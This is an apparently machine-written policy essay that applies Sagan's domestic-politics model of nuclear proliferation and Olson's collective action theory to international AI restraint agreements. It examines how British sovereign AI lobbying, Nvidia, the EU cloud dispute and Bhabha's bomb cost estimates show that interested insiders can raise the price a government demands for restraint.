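# How domestic scientific and industrial coalitions raise the price of restraint in national AI programmes

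## Restraint agreements and the domestic-politics model of proliferation

Restraint agreements for artificial intelligence (AI) are proposed treaties, none of them in force, under which states would promise not to build the most capable AI systems. Their proponents fear that such systems could escape human control, help people make biological weapons, or set off a conflict between great powers. Several of the proposals would offer states benefits for signing, much as the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, promotes civilian nuclear power in exchange for safeguards.

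Whether a government would accept a restraint agreement depends on how much it values its own AI programme, and much of its information about that value comes from people whose livelihoods depend on the programme. *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, by the political scientist Scott Sagan (1996), describes how scientists, military officers and politicians with a stake in a weapons programme can persuade a government to support it, whether or not it serves the country. Applying this account of nuclear weapons to AI is an inference, and the two kinds of programme differ in important ways.

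*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Restraint* is a state's commitment not to develop frontier AI, or to stay below an agreed limit. The *benefit package* is what other states offer in return, such as money, computing capacity, access to models or roles in joint projects. The *reservation price* is the smallest benefit package for which a government would accept restraint.

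Suppose a government believes that its AI programme will be worth $10 billion to the country over the next decade, after costs. It also believes that the agreement, which would collapse without its signature, would make the country safer, and it values that safety at $4 billion. By signing it loses $6 billion on balance, so $6 billion is its reservation price. It would accept a package worth $7 billion and turn down one worth $5 billion. Now suppose that the scientists who run the programme persuade the cabinet that the true value is $13 billion. The reservation price goes up to $9 billion and the $7 billion offer fails, although nothing about the technology or the treaty has changed. (The figures are invented.)

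The states in question include some that trail the leaders. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, January 2025) identified the United States and China as the main hosts of frontier developers, and noted that companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were trying to join them. A government further behind may still want *sovereign AI*, meaning models, computing capacity or services under national control.

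### What the proposals offer

The most demanding version is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the danger of AI escaping human control. Superintelligence here means AI far better than people at every intellectual task. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and members would ban any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps by which a model learns. Runs above 10<sup>22</sup> would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was already public when Scher and colleagues wrote the treaty, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so the ban would cover training runs of a size that some national developers had already completed.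 Members would also ban research that makes general-purpose models more capable, and would require inspection of every cluster of AI chips larger than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025.

In return, Scher and colleagues mention security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The rules on chips are a stronger inducement, because only members could own or run large numbers of AI chips. Sales between members would carry a presumption of approval, and sales to outsiders a presumption of denial. The draft's commentary describes the freedom to make and hold chips without a hostile response as a "positive incentive to join", with economic sanctions available if a state needs more persuading.

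Many of the states concerned can already buy chips, so this benefit works mostly by making refusal worse. A programme that cannot get chips is worth less, so the government has less to lose by signing and its reservation price falls. The offer is also less valuable to a government that hopes to build a chip industry. Transfers of chipmaking equipment carry no presumption of approval, even between members, and each would need the consent of a council that initially consists of the United States and China.

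*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a milder bargain, the Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT. A new international agency would set safeguards for frontier AI and check whether states comply. Only compliant states could import state-of-the-art chips in quantity. Belfield expects this leverage to last because chips go out of date within years or even months, which makes them hard to stockpile. States would give up freedom from oversight but could still train frontier models if they met the safeguards. This is restraint only in a loose sense, and a programme's supporters would probably resist it less than a ban. Belfield does foresee resentment from large chip importers without effective regulation of their own, and names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

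Dennis and colleagues offer a menu of benefits where the other two proposals set out treaties. Rich AI states or companies could share:

- the inputs to AI development (computing power, skilled people, data, knowledge of training methods);
- access to finished models, for instance through subsidised or cheaper use;
- financial proceeds, such as a portion of company profits or tax revenue.

Money is useful to the recipient, who can spend it on anything, while cloud computing power gives more control to the giver, who can scale it up or withdraw it. The giver could make any such benefit conditional on joining an international agreement. The argument from Dennis and colleagues that bears most directly on restraint is that, if the promise to share is credible, a state that is behind may gain more by cutting its own AI investment and enjoying the shared benefits than by running a risky race it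 will probably lose.

Dennis and colleagues also report reasons to doubt this. Some models of AI competition suggest that sharing technology narrows the gap between leader and follower, which could tempt the follower into a race it would otherwise have avoided. The leaders might also break their promise, leaving a country that had planned around the benefits more dependent than before. A government that fears this will value the package less, so the leaders have to offer more to make up the difference. Dennis and colleagues also note that some states may stay out of agreements altogether for fear of holding back their domestic AI industries.

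*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists additional incentives, including a joint international laboratory that would pool money and talent. It also describes a scheme under which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed and that some less capable states have not, and it expects the signatories to press the others to follow. It also notes that most proposals envisage eventually lifting the limits. That should make restraint somewhat easier to accept, because a country that pauses loses less than one that stops for good.

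None of these proposals has been implemented. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty does not exist, though they think an understanding of the risks could create it. Belfield expects institutions of this sort to take years or decades.

The proposals also mostly treat the state as a single party that weighs gains against losses, as does the game theory. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a moratorium on superintelligence becomes possible once the harm from an uncontrolled system exceeds the expected benefits of geopolitical supremacy. This result is useful if the state can be trusted to know both quantities. In practice particular people estimate them, and some of those people would lose their budgets if the estimates favoured signing.

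### Three explanations of why states build the bomb

When Sagan wrote, most American policymakers and scholars were confident that a state seeks nuclear weapons when it faces a serious military threat that it cannot meet in another way. He called this consensus dangerously inadequate and compared this security model with two others. In the security model, a state whose rival gets the bomb must either build its own or rely on a nuclear ally for protection, and states hold back when threats fade. In the domestic-politics model, nuclear weapons are tools that serve the interests of groups inside the state. In the norms model, they are symbols. A government may want the bomb because it believes that modern states have one, just as a small, poor country may run a national airline. Under different norms, it may give up its weapons to show that it is respectable.

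The right benefit package depends on which model applies. If fear drives the programme, the package has to include protection, such as an ally's guarantee. If the programme is a symbol, the package has to offer standing, perhaps through a seat on a council or a visible part in a joint laboratory. If domestic interests drive it, a payment to the treasury may not reach the people whose opposition matters, and Sagan suggested offering them other work and other sources of prestige. He found that each model explains some cases well and others poorly, and warned that a policy based on one model can make matters worse where another applies.

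Sagan criticised the evidence for the security model. Its supporters rely on what leaders say about their own motives, and leaders have a strong incentive to claim that they acted for the nation. Supporters also rely on timing, working backwards from a decision to build weapons until they find a threat, then concluding that the threat must have caused the decision. Sagan proposed studying how governments actually reached their nuclear decisions.

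### How the domestic-politics model works

Sagan finds three recurring kinds of actor in the case histories. One is the nuclear energy establishment, which includes officials in state laboratories and those who run civilian reactors. Another is particular units of the professional military, often in the air force and sometimes in a navy that wants nuclear propulsion. The third is politicians in countries where a party or the mass public strongly favours the bomb. Together they can be called a *programme coalition*, meaning the laboratories, firms, ministries and politicians that gain from a national programme and press for it. Its members are the *insiders*, as distinct from the public, which pays for the programme.

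The process runs from the bottom up.

1. Scientists in a state laboratory come up with a weapon. They favour it because the work is technically exciting and because it keeps money and prestige flowing to the laboratory.
2. They look for a sponsor in the armed forces, a service or branch whose duties and budget give it a reason to want that weapon. If none exists they may help to create one.
3. Scientists and officers then seek wider support in the executive or the legislature. They do it by shaping what politicians believe about the costs and benefits of the programme. They also encourage extreme views of foreign threats, back sympathetic politicians and lobby for bigger budgets.
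4. If the coalition becomes strong enough to control the government's decision, the programme thrives. Control can be direct, through political power, or indirect, through control of information.

The indirect route in the last step matters most for a restraint agreement. A minister weighing a benefit package needs an estimate of what the programme will cost and deliver, and the people best able to supply one may be insiders. Scientists who have given ten years to a project often sincerely believe in it, and their optimism raises the reservation price just as deliberate exaggeration would.

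Foreign threats still matter in this account, because they give people who already wanted the programme an occasion to press for it. But a threat is open to interpretation, so a rival's test does not dictate a response. Sagan calls weapons programmes "solutions looking for a problem", and he thinks India's case fits this account best.

Realists, the scholars behind the security model, reply that the selfish interests of officials and officers settle only secondary questions. They accept that bureaucratic infighting may decide whether a country has 500 intercontinental missiles or 1,000, but think that when an enemy gets the bomb, a consensus to answer in kind will soon form with or without a lobby. They could argue similarly that if a hostile power were close to a decisive lead in AI, most governments would want to respond however weak their AI laboratories were politically. But some restraint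 agreements are about quantities, such as a ceiling on training or a permitted number of chips. Realists concede that domestic politics can decide quantities, which leaves the coalition room to influence these agreements.

A more serious weakness, which Sagan admits, is that no well-developed theory identifies when such coalitions form and when they become strong enough to get their way. He took the model's logic largely from studies of how the United States and the Soviet Union bought weapons during the Cold War, and both had enormous military industries. Almost any country with a national AI programme will contain people who gain from it, so their existence alone is little evidence of how much harder they can make restraint. Analysts may also be tempted to start from a programme, work backwards to a lobby and treat the lobby as the explanation, which is the fault Sagan found in the security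 model.

### Where an AI programme differs from a bomb programme

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. Critics of the comparison object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private actors do much of its development, that it is harder to detect, and that experts disagree about its risks. Hatz answers that such differences can make the comparison useful, because they show which lessons will not transfer. For the domestic-politics model, the differences change who is in the coalition and how easily anyone can check its claims.

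The scientists in Sagan's account work in state weapons laboratories, which have one customer. An AI company may have private investors and many customers, so it can carry on after a ministry loses interest. A government that signed a restraint agreement would therefore have to bind its companies as well as itself, as the draft by Scher and colleagues requires of each member. On the other hand, a firm with other lines of business might lose less by giving up frontier work than a laboratory that does nothing else.

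Unlike nuclear weapons, AI models can also earn fees from the public and make other industries more productive. Some of the value that insiders claim for a programme may therefore be real, which makes exaggeration harder to spot. The contrast is not absolute, since nuclear establishments ran power reactors too. But usefulness also gives the other side something to bargain with, because a country that forgoes its own frontier model can still use someone else's. The nearest nuclear equivalent is an ally's promise to retaliate, which is harder to test before it is needed.

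AI programmes also depend heavily on foreign suppliers. According to Belfield, each of the controlled dual-use goods in the nuclear trade has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. Scher and colleagues put the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips at around 90 percent, and say that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. A few governments can thus cut off a sovereign programme, which gives them more leverage in any negotiation. But suppliers earn money from every such programme, so they have a reason to encourage it. An AI coalition could therefore include a foreign supplier, unlike the domestic coalitions Sagan describes.

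Opinions differ on how easily a programme could continue in secret after its government had signed a restraint agreement. Some critics think AI is hard to detect, but Scher and colleagues believe intelligence services could probably find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are less sure about much smaller ones, which might satisfy a determined group of insiders.

Finally, a country that has built a working bomb has it for decades, but an AI programme has to keep improving to stay at the frontier. Its supporters therefore have to win the argument for new chips and new money every few years. A restraint agreement would add to the opposition they face each time, but it would also have to survive each of those arguments.

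## Who gains from a national AI programme

In Britain in September 2026, a group of firms sent an open letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, asking for at least £20 billion over five years for sovereign AI. Koopman (2026) reported in *'Resilience or reliance'* that Cosine, a young British company that builds AI models, had coordinated the letter. The signatories warned that a country without reliable computing power and models of its own would come to depend on other people's decisions and infrastructure.

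Koopman and Woollacott (2026), in *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*, describe what they wanted:

- public investment, procurement guarantees and co-investment, to build computing capacity, power supply, data centres and networks for government, defence, universities and strategic industry;
- backing for British models in areas such as cyber security, defence, science and public services;
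- changes to planning law, energy policy and procurement, plus long-term contracts and a fast-track buying route for urgent national priorities;
- a Sovereign AI Capability Plan within 90 days, and a ten-year strategy with cross-party support.

The £20 billion is forty times the government's £500 million Sovereign AI Fund and about eighteen times the £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan of June 2026. Some of it would be guarantees and co-investment, so taxpayers could end up paying much less.

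Procurement guarantees might be worth more to some firms than grants. A company with a guaranteed buyer can borrow, hire and build before it has any other customer, while the taxpayer carries the risk that nobody else wants the product. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* sets aside £150 million for a cautious version, an advance market commitment, which is a binding promise to buy new chips if they meet a specification the government publishes beforehand. Guarantees without such a condition would be worth more to suppliers and less to the public.

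All eight of the signatories that Koopman and Woollacott name could plausibly sell something to the programme they asked for.

| Signatory | Home country | What it could sell |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Britain | AI models |
| BT | Britain | Networks, data-centre sites, cloud and AI services |
| Kainos | Britain | Software and digital services for government |
| PA Consulting | Britain (American parent) | Advice and project management |
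| HPE | United States | Supercomputers and servers |
| Leonardo | Italy | Defence systems that use AI |
| Sopra Steria | France | IT services for public bodies |
| Telefónica Tech | Spain | Cloud and cyber security services |

The entries for Cosine and BT rest on direct evidence of what they sell or plan to sell. The others are inferences from each firm's existing business, and Leonardo might be as much a customer as a supplier. Journalists also tend to name the best-known signatories, so the full list may include more firms that only want to use British AI. Still, five of these eight firms are foreign or have a foreign parent, and a programme meant to reduce dependence on foreign technology could pay all five.

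### Model developers

Constantin (2026), in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*, describes Cosine as barely three years old. On 8 June, the company announced in *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026) that a coalition of banks, defence contractors and other large institutions would help to design a British model. Its members include BAE Systems, Babcock, BT, HSBC, Leonardo, Lloyds, NatWest, PwC, Telefónica Tech, Thales UK and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. They signed a memorandum of understanding to help define the model's uses, security rules and governance standards, but Cosine announced no orders from them.

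The state gave Cosine 500,000 hours of chip time on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol. Startups Magazine values the chip time at millions of pounds, and reports that the venture arm of the Sovereign AI Fund also secured an option to invest in Cosine's next funding round. If it uses the option, the state will be Cosine's patron, part-owner and probably customer. Officials who manage the investment would then have their own reason to want the company to do well.

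The UK Sovereign AI Fund also advertises equity investments of up to £10 million, up to a million hours of chip time for each startup, fast-track visas for staff, and awards and contracts of up to £10 million. UK ministers separately offered startups a route into public contracts, with payment upfront where appropriate, in *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. Other governments distribute support differently (South Korea has made its developers compete for it), but the recipients have a similar interest in seeing it continue.

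The new model, Lumen Sovereign, is being trained on a machine that uses GH200 chips from Nvidia, an American company, although Cosine says the model will operate with "zero dependence on foreign infrastructure". Cosine is building it by enlarging an existing mixture-of-experts model, in which only part of the network works on each input, and does not name the original. A British bank could benefit from running the result on its own computers without sending data abroad, but Britain would still need American chips to train the next version.

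Lumen Sovereign is also unlikely to be frontier AI, although Cosine uses the phrase. If each chip sustains 40 percent of its peak speed at 16-bit precision, half a million hours on these chips comes to roughly 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, about a fifth of what DeepSeek-V3 took. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a run of that size would need approval and monitoring but would fall just below the threshold for a ban. Counting the original model's training could push it over. The treaty's ban on research into more capable general-purpose models would also limit what Cosine could do next, so the company has reason to oppose the treaty even if its current project could go ahead.

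In Sagan's account, scientists who want a weapon look for a sponsor in the armed forces. Cosine's coalition served a similar purpose, because a minister who doubts a startup's word about what the country needs may listen to BAE Systems or HSBC. The timing also helped, as City AM's *Britain's first sovereign AI model secures blue-chip backing* reports that the announcement came as Keir Starmer, then prime minister, promised £400 million for specialist AI chips at London Tech Week.

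### Telecoms and cloud firms

BT earns money from sovereign AI by hosting and connecting it. TelecomTV's *BT becomes first UK provider to offer full suite of sovereign services* describes the company's connectivity, voice, cloud and AI products for public and private bodies that want to keep sensitive work in the UK. IT Brief UK reports that BT built the AI services with Nvidia and the data-centre company Nscale.

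In an April 2026 report for BT, Assembly Research estimated the productivity gain to the British economy from wider digital sovereignty at £18 billion, and the value of faster investment in British data centres at £14.6 billion by 2030. Mobile Europe, a trade publication, noted that BT did not go into great detail about the £18 billion. The estimate may be right, but BT published it while launching a line of sovereign products.

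Very little of this business depends on Britain training a frontier model. BT could host an American or French model in a British data centre and charge for the connection, storage and computing time. A restraint agreement that did not restrict its hosting business would cost BT much less than it would cost a frontier developer, and a benefit package that included computing capacity in Britain might bring BT work. BT might still support a developer's campaign, because a bigger programme would give it more to host.

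Firms also act through trade bodies. In October, Woollacott (2026) reported in *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans* that one of them, UKAI, wanted AI sovereignty in the autumn budget. UKAI complained that the government's approach was too fragmented and called for a single plan. A trade body is useful to an individual supplier because it can ask for spending on behalf of an industry, while the same request from one company would look like a sales pitch.

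### Universities and supercomputing centres

Universities receive machines, students and research money. In the *UK Compute Roadmap*, the UK government promised up to £2 billion for public computing. More than £1 billion of this is for a twentyfold expansion by 2030 of the AI Research Resource, the network of public supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI. Up to £750 million is for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh.

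The Hardware Plan adds £750 million for an AI supercomputer due in 2030, though this may overlap with the earlier promise. It also includes £45 million for doctoral training and undergraduate bursaries. One new centre for chip design will receive £12 million, and a separate training scheme will expand to support 500 more doctoral students in fields such as chip design and AI hardware.

A university that hosts a national AI supercomputer gains staff and standing, and can tell ministers from experience what researchers need. Its staff also meet the companies that use the machine. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*, an article on its website, describes a study of data poisoning (corrupting a model through its training data) run on Isambard-AI by the government's AI Security Institute, the American developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The article also welcomes the corporate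 money that arrived alongside the public investment, including up to £2 billion over five years from the American chip designer AMD.

Academics use supercomputers for much besides frontier AI. The government expects the Edinburgh supercomputer to serve climate modelling and the design of new materials, among other work. Most of these users would lose little from a limit on AI training if the machines stayed, but they could lose a great deal if the government had justified the machines as part of an AI race and withdrew the money when it left the race. A university may therefore argue for staying in the race in order to keep its computer.

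### Ministries and regions

The sponsoring ministry gets a budget and a purpose. Until July 2026 that ministry was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose secretary of state, Liz Kendall, announced the Hardware Plan. Ministers make the largest decisions themselves, but a department chooses which studies to commission and which forecasts to publish.

When the government launched the plan, for example, it said that the world market for AI chips would reach $1 trillion in the early 2030s, and that winning "just 5%" would bring Britain $50 billion in revenue and tens of thousands of jobs. It gave no reason to expect 5%. On the same day it published a study forecasting that the whole British semiconductor sector, including AI chips, would earn about £14 billion in 2030, or £17 billion if growth was high. The $50 billion is about £36 billion, more than double the higher forecast.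 The dates differ by perhaps a few years, which does not seem enough to explain the difference. The announcement also included praise from the heads of companies that stood to benefit, among them Oriole Networks, which makes optical links for AI computers, and an American venture firm whose new fund could receive up to £150 million from the state's British Business Bank.

A ministry can gain from a national AI programme and still be broken up, as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was when Burnham became prime minister in July. In Times Higher Education's *DSIT's likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders* (2026), sector leaders feared that research would become an afterthought in government. According to City AM's *'Phenomenal waste of time'*, the idea began in the Cabinet Office, and the Sovereign AI Fund moved to the business department. The Institute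 for Government, a think tank, called the change a mistake. It thought DSIT had strongly supported important British sectors, and worried that three departments would now have to work out how to divide DSIT's role.

The coalition could not save the ministry that represented it, even though the universities and technology firms objected. But the fund survived the move, and Burnham promoted Narayan to minister for AI. Within days, Narayan was warning that nations had a "narrow window" to shape the technology. The programme evidently had supporters elsewhere in government, so foreign negotiators should not assume that it depends on a single department.

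Regions that host data centres want jobs, investment and better power connections. Their politicians can press for these in parliament and in negotiations over where to build. British regions have received less than they hoped for. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, reports that London still has 80 percent of the country's operating data-centre capacity, and that the thousands of jobs and billions of pounds promised to the northeast have not arrived. High electricity prices, about three times American levels, have added to the problem. Such a region has little to lose today if the national programme stops. It may still resist restraint, because restraint would mean giving up on a promise that local politicians have already repeated to voters. It might also accept other investment more readily than a laboratory would, since a data centre's tax revenue does not depend on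 whose model it runs.

### Nvidia as promoter and supplier

Nvidia designs the chips that most national AI programmes buy, and it encourages governments to have these programmes. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared alongside Starmer at London Tech Week in June 2025. In TechInformed's *Nvidia can boost UK's digital infrastructure, says Huang*, he calls the British AI scene perfect for take-off and "just missing one thing", its own infrastructure, which Nvidia sells.

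Nvidia convened and hosted the first UK Sovereign AI Industry Forum, according to its *'AI Maker, Not an AI Taker'*. The founding members included Babcock, BAE Systems, Barclays, BT, National Grid and Standard Chartered. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Unveils New UK Partnerships at London Tech Week* also reports a commitment to supply 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Nscale and 4,000 to Nebius, both cloud companies. Scher and colleagues put the price of the older, less advanced H100 at about $31,000, and at that price the 14,000 chips would cost more than $430 million.

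A year later, Nvidia reported in *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action* that dozens of participants from government, industry and startups had joined the forum. The company was working with the science ministry on AI skills and on the next generation of mobile networks, with testbeds at four universities. It had also given new courses to people from more than 30 British universities. These courses are useful to the people who take them, but they also produce engineers who know Nvidia's tools, which makes it more expensive to switch to another supplier later.

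Babcock, BAE Systems and BT, all members of Nvidia's forum, later joined Cosine's coalition, and BT also signed the £20 billion letter. Starmer wanted Britain to be an "AI maker, not an AI taker", Nvidia used the phrase as a headline, and Cosine ended its 2026 announcement with nearly the same words. These links show that a foreign supplier helped bring together the domestic firms that would ask for more spending, but they do not show that Nvidia directed the later campaigns.

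Nvidia has a large stake in national AI programmes. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in August 2025 that the company expected more than $20 billion in revenue from sovereign AI that financial year, over double the year before. That would be many times the size of Britain's £500 million fund, and it would come from many governments. If one country signed a restraint agreement, Nvidia would lose a customer for training chips but might keep selling chips for running existing models. An agreement among many countries would threaten far more of its business.

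### Europe's dispute over cloud computing

Foreign suppliers do not all want the same thing, as a dispute in the European Union shows. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) explains that the Commission wants to address the EU's shortage of computing capacity and its dependence on non-EU providers of cloud and AI computing. The idea came from a 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank. The Parliament and the member states had also called for more digital sovereignty.

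Several stakeholders inside the EU support the proposal. Others, mostly from outside, worry that they will lose access to the European cloud market and consider the law discriminatory. One would expect roughly this division if each side were thinking about sales. A study for the Parliament's industry committee confirmed that American firms dominate almost every major layer of software in Europe, so they have the most to lose from any preference for European providers. The American government has its own interest and has pressed the EU to weaken its digital rules more generally.

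Public contracts matter greatly in such a dispute because governments, hospitals and universities are large buyers of cloud services. A rule that reserved some of those contracts for European providers would give them revenue without a grant. Public bodies might pay higher prices, or get poorer service where the European product is worse, and either effect would be much harder to see than a request for £20 billion. A provider that had built data centres to serve those contracts would have strong reasons to defend the rule.

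Amazon, Microsoft and Google compete with European cloud providers for customers, while Nvidia can sell chips to all of them. A push for European computing capacity therefore creates opponents among the American cloud companies and a supporter in Nvidia. Negotiators who hoped that American companies would help them discourage foreign AI programmes would have to allow for Nvidia's interest in supplying those programmes.

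Mistral, a French model developer, shows how a company can benefit from presenting itself as Europe's own. It is the EU's closest equivalent to a *national champion* in general-purpose AI, meaning a domestic firm that the state favours with money, contracts or protection for strategic reasons. In 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, Mistral argued against strict obligations on developers of general-purpose models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was one of its advisers and shareholders, and the French government pushed for lighter rules. Supporters of lighter rules said that heavy regulation would hold back European companies trying to catch up with American ones.

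In February 2024, less than three months after negotiators had agreed on the law, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft to distribute its models through Microsoft's cloud. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled. The deal shows that a company can ask for special treatment as an alternative to American technology while helping an American company sell that technology. It does not show that Mistral's argument was insincere, because a small developer needs computing power and customers wherever it can find them, and the rules would have burdened Mistral whoever its partners were. In June 2025 Mistral moved further into infrastructure, announcing a European cloud service that would run on 18,000 Nvidia chips.

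### Why insiders organise and taxpayers mostly do not

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a large stake often defeat large groups with a small one. When a group gets its way, all its members benefit, including those who did nothing, so each is tempted to leave the work to the others. In a small group, one member may gain enough from success to justify acting alone, and members can easily see who isn't contributing. Neither is true in a group of millions, so a large group usually stays unorganised unless it can compel its members to contribute or reward those who do.

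In a simple model, someone will lobby when *p* × *g* > *c*, where *p* is how much lobbying raises the chance of success, *g* is what the person would gain from success, and *c* is the cost of lobbying.

Take a firm that expects to win 2 percent of a £20 billion programme and to keep a tenth of its sales as profit. It would gain £40 million. A campaign costing £500,000 is worth paying for if it raises the chance of the programme by more than 1.25 percentage points. Now take a British resident, whose share of the cost would be roughly £290 over five years, or less than £60 a year. If the resident could lower the chance of the programme by the same 1.25 points, the expected saving would be under £4, which hardly covers the time it takes to write to a member of parliament. And one letter would move the odds by far less. (The firm's share of sales, its profit margin and the cost of its campaign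 are invented.)

Olson also expected the members with the most to gain to do most of the organising, and smaller members to exploit them by benefiting without contributing. The British letter does not fit this neatly, since Cosine coordinated it and is tiny beside BT. This may be because BT has many other products, whereas Cosine depends on customers and ministers believing that Britain needs its own models. Adding a signature to someone else's letter also takes almost no effort, so the number of signatories is weak evidence of how hard each would fight.

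People who would benefit from restraint are in much the same position as taxpayers. If an agreement made an AI catastrophe less likely, everyone would be a little safer whether or not they had campaigned for it, and no company could charge them for it. Non-profits and worried researchers do campaign for restraint, and finance ministries and others competing for the same budget sometimes resist big programmes for reasons of their own. But few of them stand to gain or lose as much money from the decision as a supplier does.

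Olson's argument also applies to any benefit the public gets from a sovereign programme. If the programme protected the country from a foreign government that might one day cut off its AI, that benefit would be spread over millions of people, and few of them would lobby for it. The suppliers might then be the only people pressing for something the public needed. The theory predicts who will organise, but not whether what they ask for is worth the money.

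### Interested parties can be right

The way to check a supplier's claim is therefore to see whether people with nothing to sell accept it. Many such people share the worry about dependence that Cosine and BT expressed. In July 2026 civil society groups wrote to Burnham about the power of American technology companies. ARTICLE 19's *Letter to PM Burnham* (2026) describes an economy "quietly wired to serve a handful of dominant US-based technology firms". These groups have causes to promote, but they are not selling data centres. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* reports that British MPs warned in the same year that the country might not be able to count on its allies for access to critical technologies.

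Their remedy has much less independent support. The civil society groups want the government to curb the power of the large companies. Brookings (2026), an American think tank, argues for "managed interdependence", in which a country maps its dependencies at each layer of the technology, spreads its purchases over more suppliers and partners, and insists on standards that make it easy to switch. That could still be costly, but it does not require a country to own everything.

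Alwin Magimay, who leads AI work at PA Consulting, one of the signatories, concedes part of this. He told SC Media UK that businesses can achieve considerable sovereignty through domestic hosting, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and systems that let them switch providers, but he added that a strategic dependency remains if foreign companies control the most capable models. This dependency is the strongest reason for a country to want its own frontier model. It also matters for restraint, because a benefit package that gave reliable access to such models would have to address it. Spending on British infrastructure may not remove the dependency. Tristan Shortland, the technology chief of an IT services company, pointed out in the same article that sovereignty does not automatically create capability.

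The case that Britain depends heavily on foreign AI is much better supported than the case for spending £20 billion to address this. A minister could easily accept both together, because the same firms described the problem and supplied the figure.

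## How interested experts shape estimates of cost and value

A government that relies on insiders to value its AI programme will find their estimates hard to check. Most people who have built something similar already work for the programme or hope to. Outsiders know less, and secrecy may stop them from learning more. A minister can ask for a second opinion, but in a small country the second expert may have close ties to the first, for example as a former student.

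An optimistic adviser can underestimate a programme's cost and duration and overestimate its chance of success and its benefits. These errors compound, so the overall estimate can be far off even when each error is modest.

Suppose a programme will cost $10 billion, all of it at the start, and has a 40 percent chance of producing a competitive model in eight years. Success would then be worth $40 billion. A government that discounts the future at 5 percent a year should value that at about $27 billion today, and a 40 percent chance of it at $10.8 billion. After costs, the programme is worth about $0.8 billion. The table shows what happens if advisers are optimistic about one estimate at a time, and then about all four. (The figures are invented.)

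| Estimate | Careful | Optimistic | Programme's apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $10 billion | $8 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Time | 8 years | 6 years | $1.9 billion |
| Chance of success | 40% | 50% | $3.5 billion |
| Benefit | $40 billion | $50 billion | $3.5 billion |
| All four together | | | $10.7 billion |

Each estimate is off by no more than a quarter, but together they make the programme look about thirteen times as valuable as it is. Leaving aside any safety the agreement would bring, the government would turn down a $5 billion benefit package, six times what the programme is really worth. The error is this large because the programme's benefits barely exceed its costs. Optimism would matter less for a programme worth many times its cost, but few governments would trade such a programme away.

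Errors in cost and schedule estimates tend to occur together, since a project that finishes early spends less on salaries. In AI, a delay can do more harm than the discount rate implies, because a model that would have been competitive in year six may be well behind its rivals by year eight.

### Bhabha's price for a bomb

Sagan thinks India's first nuclear test, in May 1974, is the case that best fits the domestic-politics model. The political argument that led to it was partly about price. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who founded India's nuclear programme and chaired its Atomic Energy Commission, had for years spoken confidently about India's ability to build a bomb. In December 1959 he said that India could already make atomic weapons if it wanted to. In February 1961 he estimated that it would take about two years, and on 4 October 1964 he said it would take 18 months from a decision.

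Eight days after China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, Bhabha said on Indian radio that 50 atomic bombs would cost less than $21 million, and 50 two-megaton hydrogen bombs about $31.5 million. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2001), an online history that draws on books by George Perkovich and Raj Chengappa, traces these figures to Plowshare, an American scheme to dig harbours and mines with nuclear explosives. American officials had projected a price of $350,000 for a ten-kiloton device. Fifty would cost $17.5 million at that price, so Bhabha's figure for atomic bombs allowed a small margin.

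Bhabha's figure of $350,000 was roughly what it cost the United States to make one more device after it had spent tens of billions of dollars on a weapons industry and built tens of thousands of warheads. India had no such industry. The figure left out reactors, the plants that separate plutonium from used fuel, and the development work that scientists would have to abandon. It also left out the aircraft or missiles to carry the bombs, which typically cost several times as much as the bombs. China had spent more than $4 billion by 1964, although its programme was broader than the one Bhabha described.

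Lal Bahadur Shastri, who had become prime minister in June, opposed an Indian bomb on moral grounds and because he thought the country was too poor. He relied on an estimate of $42–84 million, two to four times Bhabha's. Sagan does not say how many bombs this estimate covered, so the two figures may not be directly comparable.

Members of parliament who wanted the bomb used Bhabha's numbers against Shastri, and some of them belonged to his own Congress party. Shastri rebuked members for quoting the numbers, which he said rested on American costs that did not apply to India. A Communist member pointed out that India had only a few kilograms of plutonium, enough for perhaps two very small bombs. Another complained that Bhabha, a government official, should not be making such statements. So politicians could see some of what the estimate omitted, but they had no scientist of comparable standing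 to say so for them, because Bhabha's reputation was enormous and the law tightly controlled nuclear information.

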